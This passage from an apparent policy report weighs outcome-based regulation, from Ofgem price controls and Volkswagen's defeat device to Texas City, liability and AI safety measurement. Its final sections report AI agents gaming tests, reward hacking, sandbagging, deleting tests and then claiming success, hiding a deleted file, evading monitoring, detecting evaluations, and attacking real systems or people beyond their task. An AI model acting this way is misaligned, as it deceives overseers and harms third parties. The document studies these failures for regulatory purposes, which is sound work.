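Ofgem wants outputs to be specific, measurable and largely within a company's control. Where it is less sure that it can set a fair target or measure performance reliably, it tends to rely on reputational incentives. That seems sensible, because a large payment tied to a poor measure could do more harm than no payment.

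Ofgem has not yet set a fixed budget for much of the spending. Electricity transmission may need more than £70 billion over the five years, and Ofgem will approve many projects only once their cost and purpose are clearer. If it had guessed all the costs in 2025, it might have overpaid some companies by billions and left others unable to build. But the later Ofgem sets a budget, the more it must rely on reviewing the company's plans instead of letting the company profit from keeping its costs below a fixed price.

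Companies paid for outputs must still submit papers explaining the engineering case, cost and benefits of major projects. Ofgem also pays a bonus for business plans that it considers ambitious and good value, and penalises poor ones. It approved 18 per cent more in its final decision in December 2025 than in its draft decision that July, partly because companies supplied better evidence and partly because it updated its own calculations. The increase for gas transmission was £0.7 billion.

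Some of the companies' papers changed Ofgem's decisions, so they are not necessarily empty. But the changes allowed more spending, and Ofgem has to judge whether the evidence shows a real need or the request is just well argued.

### Costs fell, and so did some service

The best evidence for price caps comes from British electricity networks in the 1990s. Littlechild, who became the electricity regulator, reports that the distributors' operating costs fell by about 20 per cent in real terms between 1994/95 and 1997/98. Successive caps cut distribution prices by more than half over about a decade. Transmission prices in England and Wales fell by about 40 per cent over a slightly shorter period.

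These figures do not isolate the effect of the caps. The government had just sold the companies, which had built up decades of inefficiency under state ownership, and private owners might have cut costs under other rules too. Littlechild also designed the system he is judging. In the following decade, the caps brought no significant price reduction on average, which suggests that much of the early gain came from a one-time removal of waste.

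The caps were also hard to defend politically. The government had set the first ones generously so that investors would buy the companies, and the companies' profits rose sharply. Newspapers demanded that Littlechild take back the excess. He thought this would discourage further savings, which would eventually have benefited customers. He had already ordered an average price cut of 14 per cent for 1995, but he reopened his decision and in July 1995 added 11.5 percentage points to the cut planned for 1996. He now thinks he should probably have secured some benefit for customers sooner, perhaps through a one-off price reduction.

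A firm that expects the regulator to intervene has less reason to cut costs. In the earlier example, a capped firm that expected to lose its savings after two years would count on keeping £18 million instead of £30 million. Under later British controls, firms share profits and losses with customers from the start. This sharing weakens the incentive to cut costs but probably makes the regulator's promise easier to keep.

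Evidence on quality is less favourable. Foreman-Peck, in *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom*, found that public concern about the telephone service peaked in 1987, three years after the sale, and that fewer customers rated BT efficient than in 1983. BT's cap limited its prices but did not reward good service. Customers may have expected more from a private company, so their ratings are only rough evidence that service got worse.

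Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) tested the effect on quality more directly by comparing American electricity distributors with and without incentive regulation. Those under incentive regulation had longer power cuts, though not clearly more frequent ones. Explicit quality standards offset this effect where regulators had also set them.

A likely reason is that a distributor can save money at once by employing fewer repair crews, which makes each power cut last longer, while neglected lines may take years to develop more faults. Regulators chose the rules in the study rather than having them assigned at random, so other differences between states could explain part of the result. Still, the result fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect unrewarded work, and it suggests a practical remedy.

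Quality standards can distort effort too. If a regulator rewards a distributor for cutting customers' average time without power, restoring a town of 10,000 customers an hour sooner counts 200 times as much as doing the same for a village of 50. A separate limit on how long any customer can go without power would protect the village.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Safety regulators face the same problem of choosing what to measure when they set performance standards. New Zealand based its whole building code on such standards in 1991, after a review found the old rules inefficient and expensive to follow.

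May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes how the new system worked. The code set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and builders could meet them with new materials and methods. Developers could choose either the local council or a private certifier to confirm that a building met the code, and the council had to accept a private certifier's certificate. The law did not require inspections during construction.

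Builders began using new kinds of exterior cladding, including synthetic stucco. In the mid-1990s, people began to find that some buildings with this cladding leaked, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002. Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes leaked. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) cite an estimated financial liability of NZ$11.3 billion.

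The failure was partly due to the code, which official investigators found had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. Councils and certifiers also lacked the knowledge to judge new cladding. Many certifiers had little training, and developers could choose the council area or certifier that seemed most lenient. May calls the result a "race to the bottom". A similar race could develop among auditors competing for AI developers' business.

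The long delay before anyone noticed the damage made all this far more expensive. Suppose builders put up 5,000 homes a year with faulty cladding. If the leaks take five years to appear and officials take two more to act, 35,000 homes will have the fault. If an inspector notices missing drainage behind the cladding during the first year, only 5,000 will. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-Based Regulation* also criticises the weak feedback from local authorities, which might have revealed the pattern sooner had it been better.

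May does not think detailed rules would have prevented the leaks, because similar cladding also failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada updated its requirements, and American code writers revised theirs, but New Zealand's problem kept growing. May therefore blames the way New Zealand checked buildings more than the idea of regulating by performance. New Zealand's government seems to have agreed, since *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the system that replaced the old one in 2004 was more conservative but still based on performance.

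### Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

A car's exhaust can be measured immediately, so Volkswagen's fraud had a different cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit and tests this by running the car through a set pattern of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen wanted to sell "clean diesel" cars in America, but some of its engines could not meet the limit without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*.

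Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* explains that a trap in the exhaust system controlled nitrogen oxides during the test, but the software defeated those controls on the road. Volkswagen evaded the standard for seven years. The case led to a $14.7 billion judgment, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

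The EPA had brought a similar case in 1998 against the leading makers of heavy diesel engines. Their engines had passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. After some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mix in a way that made the engines more responsive but the exhaust dirtier. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the EPA's largest enforcement settlement.

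American rules ban such "defeat devices". EPA's *Prohibition of defeat devices* also lets the agency test a car under conditions that drivers normally meet. But this power deters cheating only if the regulator uses it. Suppose the regulator picks one model in 20 each year for a surprise road test that would always reveal the software. A manufacturer that cheats for seven years has about a 30 per cent chance of getting caught. If the regulator tests one model in five, the chance rises to about 79 per cent.

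Cars often emit more on the road than in the laboratory even when nobody cheats, because real drivers accelerate harder or drive in colder weather. AEI therefore warns against treating every gap between the two as fraud. People still breathe the extra pollution, so a regulator should make its test resemble ordinary driving as well as catch cheats.

Any predictable test has this weakness if the thing being tested can behave differently elsewhere. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised a related concern, that the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by Gemini. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, and an inspector who found that code would have strong evidence of intent. Such evidence may be much harder to find in an AI model.

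### When a regulator can rely on results

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that this approach can fail when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. New Zealand failed on all three because its code barely described a weathertight building and few people checked whether walls kept out water. The EPA could define and measure nitrogen oxides but did not monitor them well enough on the road.

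A precise definition can still leave out something important. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), also by Coglianese, gives the example of American medicine bottles, which once had to pass a test showing that children could not easily open them. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually tested whether adults could open them too. Early air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but created new dangers for children and smaller adults.

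Harm is easiest to measure when it is frequent and visible, as with smoke from a chimney with a continuous monitor. For rare disasters, regulators often have to use predictions instead. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where officials and researchers discussed this problem. To show that a building is safe in a fire, for example, an engineer may simulate how the fire spreads and how people react to the alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm chooses assumptions that make its design look safe.

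A standard based on predicted performance can bring back the problems of a safety case, because the regulator must again decide whether to believe the firm's argument. If the regulator also dictates how the firm simulates performance, the firm loses much of the freedom that a performance standard is supposed to give it. Ofgem's measure of network risk has a similar limitation, because it combines estimates of how likely equipment is to fail and what the consequences would probably be.

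Some firms would rather follow a fixed rule than find their own solution, especially small firms with few engineers. A fixed rule may also be safer when failure would be catastrophic and engineers already know a design that works. Regulators can combine fixed rules with performance standards. American rules require the ends of certain train cars to absorb energy in a crash and set how much energy they must absorb. Other rules prescribe a design but let a firm use a different one if it can show that the result is at least as good.

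The Mercatus Center argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that dictate a design, because firms can look for cheaper methods. That is plausible, but Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing the two in practice and found none. The evidence on price caps is stronger, but it doesn't settle the question for safety, because a utility's costs appear in its accounts every year, while a hazard may not become apparent for decades.

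| Outcome | How soon it appears | How someone outside the firm can check it | How far a regulator can rely on paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of power cuts | Hours | Compare company records with customers' reports | A long way, with protection for small communities |
| Time taken to repair a gas leak | Hours or days | Check repair records against calls from the public | A long way, if repairs also have to last |
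| Nitrogen oxides from a car | Immediately | Measure the exhaust on an ordinary road | A long way, if tests are hard to predict |
| Walls that keep out water | Years | Inspect them during construction and again later | Only with inspections, because payment comes too late |
| No gas explosions | Perhaps decades | Count explosions, though there may be none to count | Very little within a five-year control |

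The result must also depend mainly on the firm's own work. A storm can lengthen power cuts even at a well-run distributor, and a mild winter can make a careless one look reliable. A regulator can adjust for the weather, much as it did for the price of gas, but each adjustment gives companies something else to dispute. If the result still depends mostly on luck, a large reward makes the firm's income riskier without giving it much more reason to improve.

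Ofgem relies only partly on outcomes for gas safety. It rewards companies for repairing leaks faster, which it can measure during a five-year price control. It also funds the replacement of old iron pipes that HSE requires, rather than waiting to see which companies have explosions.

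## Judging safety by results when disasters are rare

A reactor meltdown or a catastrophe caused by an AI model is rarer than a gas leak and may never happen during the life of the company responsible. To judge that company by results, a regulator needs either an extremely long record or a more frequent kind of event that reveals the same danger.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a plant has the same chance, p, of a disaster every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find how high p could plausibly be after a clean record, statisticians look for the value that would make such a record a 1-in-20 fluke:

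(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record of 30 years would therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 10 per cent.

British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. Showing from experience alone that a plant's yearly chance of a disaster is that low would take 3 million years of operation without one. Pooling the records of 400 identical plants would cut that to 7,500 years. Even showing that the yearly chance is as low as one in 10,000 would take those plants 75 years, and by then none of the original staff and few of the original machines would remain.

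Counting people instead of plants does not solve the problem. If 1,000 people live beside a plant at any given time, 3,000 years of operation add up to 3 million person-years. But a single explosion could kill all 1,000 of them, so their risks are not independent.

Financial incentives based on results are also weaker when disasters are rare. Suppose a safety programme costing $5 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent $9 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if the regulator pays the firm $10 million for every year without a disaster, the programme raises the firm's expected annual bonus by only $900. A penalty after a disaster would have to exceed about $56 billion to make the programme worthwhile for the firm, and few firms could pay that much.

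### Low injury rates at Texas City

Many firms track minor injuries because they are common enough to count. BP did so at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent open to the air, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever in the year before the explosion. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme.

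A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Gloves and handrails can improve injury rates by preventing cuts and falls without making a tower any less likely to overflow.

Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Its managers cut spending on instruments, which raises the chance of an explosion to 1 in 100. They also run a campaign about wearing gloves, which prevents five minor injuries a year. Expected deaths rise tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the refinery will report 15 injuries instead of 20 and appear 25 per cent safer.

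The smaller failures that can lead to an explosion are a better measure. The Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Bonuses tied to those releases would have given managers a reason to replace the system. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting such events, including leaks and failures of safety equipment. But these counts rely on staff to report their own mistakes, and a bonus for having few leaks may lead staff to leave leaks unreported instead of preventing them.

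Texas City also limits what regulators can conclude from the randomized inspections in California. The drop in injury claims is good for workers, but it does not show that explosions became less likely.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability law is an outcome-based rule that requires no safety documents. A firm chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm it causes. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage over regulating in advance when firms know more about their risks than the regulator does. It works badly when a firm could not pay for all the harm, or when victims would probably not sue. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone brings a case.

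The first condition favours liability for AI developers, who have the models, the test results and the usage records. Officials know much less. But a developer can guard only against dangers it foresees, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

The second condition points towards regulation. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $100 million would remove the risk. The safeguards would save the public $500 million on average. A developer with $20 billion of assets can lose only 4 per cent of the $500 billion, so the safeguards would save it just $20 million on average and it would skip them. A developer worth $1 trillion would buy them, so liability works better for the richest companies.

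Whether victims will sue depends on the harm. If someone uses a model's advice to make a weapon, the victims may struggle to prove that the advice made a difference. A large enough catastrophe might leave no working court to hear the case.

Lawsuits over harm to identifiable people have already begun. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits. A record of the conversation may survive in cases like these, which makes the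 harm easier to trace than most AI risks.

Liability can also create paperwork. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver aboard. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A voluntary AI standard could therefore influence a court's view of what a careful developer would do.

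Kierans and colleagues think thorough documentation would help careful developers, and they cite research in the nuclear industry suggesting that it can greatly reduce a firm's exposure to liability. If so, a developer also has a reason to write documents mainly for a future judge. Whether those documents improve safety depends on how well the court can tell a useful analysis from one that is merely impressive, and safety regulators already have this difficulty.

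### Insurance and damages for near misses

Several proposals aim to make liability effective for disasters whose damages a developer could not pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts award punitive damages when a model causes modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while the company still exists and has the money.

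Suppose a certain kind of failure causes $10 million of damage 99 times in 100 and $500 billion the other time. The average damage is about $5 billion. A developer with $20 billion of assets would expect to pay only about $210 million per failure, because it can't pay more than it has. To make up the difference, a court would have to add about $4.8 billion to the award in every minor case.

That is nearly 500 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and courts normally reserve such awards for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's proposal would therefore require changing the law. A jury would also have to estimate how close the failure came to catastrophe, with no record of catastrophes to base the estimate on. And a developer that expected to pay billions for a near miss would have a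 strong reason to keep it secret.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than an ordinary auditor to find out whether a developer is careful, and it can charge careless developers higher premiums. Insurance also provides some compensation for victims if the developer goes bankrupt.

The main objection to relying on insurers is that they set prices from past claims, and a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has the same reason as the developer to ignore losses beyond what it can pay. If several insurers compete for a few large clients, they may settle for a quick review of each client's safety framework.

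Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage to the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims should receive compensation quickly, but the limit does not reduce the damage. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar limit in return for certification of their safety practices. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also weaken their reason to do anything the certificate does not require.

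Another feature of the American nuclear system might suit AI better. After a serious accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others must help pay, so each has a financial reason to care how its competitors behave. A similar pool might lead AI developers to inspect one another, though they could also use it to keep newcomers out.

### Paying for safety work in advance

Governments could also reward safety work before anything goes wrong. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who buy certified AI systems, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal. Arbel argues that these incentives would face less political resistance than mandates. The credits are meant to change where developers put their next engineers and computers. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent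 of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 per cent.

Like a cost-plus contract, a tax credit rewards spending, although the developer still pays most of the cost. Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, but doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to exploit a modest credit. They might not need such schemes, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales. A developer could honestly claim the credit for work it would have done anyway.

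Arbel also argues that companies cannot easily fake prestige, and points to an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below average. But safer workplaces may be more likely to join, and Texas City also had a low injury rate.

### When a weak standard reduces safety

Two recent economic models disagree about what minimum safety standards do to AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a provider that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money on making the product safer, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, and the firms' profits are

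Provider: δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The provider brings safety up to β<sub>0</sub>, and the specialist raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the provider receives a share δ, and c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set the two firms' costs. The squared terms make each further improvement more expensive than the last.

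Suppose the firms split revenue equally, and r, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are all $100 million.

| Standard | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

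A standard of 0.40 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no standard would. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever it starts with, so the provider spends nothing. Without the standard, spending nothing would leave the product at 0.25 and the provider with only $12.5 million.

Stricter standards for both firms double the product's safety and raise each firm's profit. The firms could not get this result just by promising to do their parts, because once the provider had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

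Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider serving several competing firms and finds no such backfiring. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, and negotiate the fee they pay the provider. A minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers total investment in safety, but a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market. Without regulation, the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy attributes the different result partly to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and leaving out competition between the firms.

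Neither model is evidence of what real companies do. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and Laufer and colleagues leave out harm to people who never buy the product. In both, the regulator can measure safety and firms that stay in the market always meet the standard, so no firm can satisfy it with a good document and an unsafe product. Their most useful result is that a rule for one company changes what its suppliers do, so a regulator that sets standards only for businesses using AI should check whether developers respond by doing less about safety.

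### Measuring how AI models behave

Like the vapour releases at Texas City, small failures by an AI model may be early signs of larger ones and happen often enough to be counted. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The cheating can be serious. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

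In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

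These scores provide information that a safety framework could not. A company's framework normally covers all its frontier models, but two Google models released within a week of each other in November scored 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers cannot simply train their models on the answers.

An average cheating rate can hide a dangerous pattern. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. The first model might be much more dangerous if the scenario where it cheated involved switching off a monitor.

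Measured rates also depend on how carefully someone looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they appeared to pass 41.5 per cent of tasks but honestly solved only 26.1 per cent, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST's rate is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's is a share of successful attempts, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats its own figures for cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

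In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under them. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. A regulator that counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

A model may also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A low rate of cheating by a single agent could therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave when a company runs hundreds together.

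Researchers can also study ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 per cent of them, and evading monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the tests. Real sessions are less artificial than laboratory tests, but they show only the behaviour that happens to come up, and few users will ask an agent to do something that could cause a catastrophe.

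### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's software did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

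Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no sabotage. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the sabotage rate at 0.3 per cent. If only the 40 trials in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test are good evidence of ordinary behaviour, the limit rises to 7.5 per cent. This reading is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would. But a model might also recognise a test without writing that down, so even the 40 trials could be unreliable.

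Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for effects of its awareness of being tested, and a judge scored how far that awareness was connected to what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from the company's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out would be to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test. If it cheated in 1 per cent of runs with the signs and 5 per cent without them, a regulator would know roughly how far to distrust the official score.

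In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think the situation isn't real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion might be the reason for it.

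### Incident reports, unannounced tests and drills

Regulators can collect evidence about behaviour in several ways, and a firm can game each of them differently.

| Method | What it measures | How a firm could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm and near misses that the firm has found | Search less, or classify incidents as minor | Publish how much the firm searched, and let outsiders search a sample |
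| Unannounced tests | Behaviour in conditions the tester chooses | Train the model to do well on anything that resembles a test | Use tasks drawn from ordinary work, and change them often |
| Timed drills | How quickly staff and equipment respond | Rehearse one emergency, or put the best team on duty | Choose the time and the type of failure at random |

The number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a fourth, which the company found while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If a regulator had fined Anthropic for each incident,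 the wider search could only have cost it money. Fining companies for failing to search or report would give them a better incentive.

Public incident counts have a similar problem. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its compilers' own evaluations, so models they tested more often had more chances to appear. Dividing incidents by the number of runs searched would make comparisons fairer.

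An unannounced test of an AI system has to be hidden from the model as well as the staff. The most convincing way to hide it is to make it closely resemble real work, but a model that can reach real systems during a test can also damage them, as AISI discovered in July.

Drills are safer, and they can provide enough data for the rule of three to be useful. If a developer orders a halt at 60 random times and it works every time, the failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. OpenAI could test its 35-second stop this way. Drills do not measure how often emergencies will occur, however. They should also start the clock at the onset of a simulated emergency, rather than at the order to halt, so that they test the monitoring too.

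Testing each safeguard separately could avoid the need for 3 million years of observation, if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a plant has one dangerous leak a year, and a disaster follows only if three safeguards all fail. If each safeguard passes 300 tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 per cent. The chance that all three fail is then below about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, after 900 tests in total.

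The calculation is wrong if the safeguards can fail together. At Texas City, the instrument that showed the level in the tower gave a false reading, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Poor maintenance can disable both devices at once. An AI model that interferes with its monitoring might likewise prevent both the alarm and the halt. If a shared cause disabled all three safeguards in one leak out of 1,000, the yearly chance of disaster would be at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. Testing each safeguard separately would probably not reveal a shared cause, so someone still has to examine what the safeguards have in common and write down why they should not fail together.
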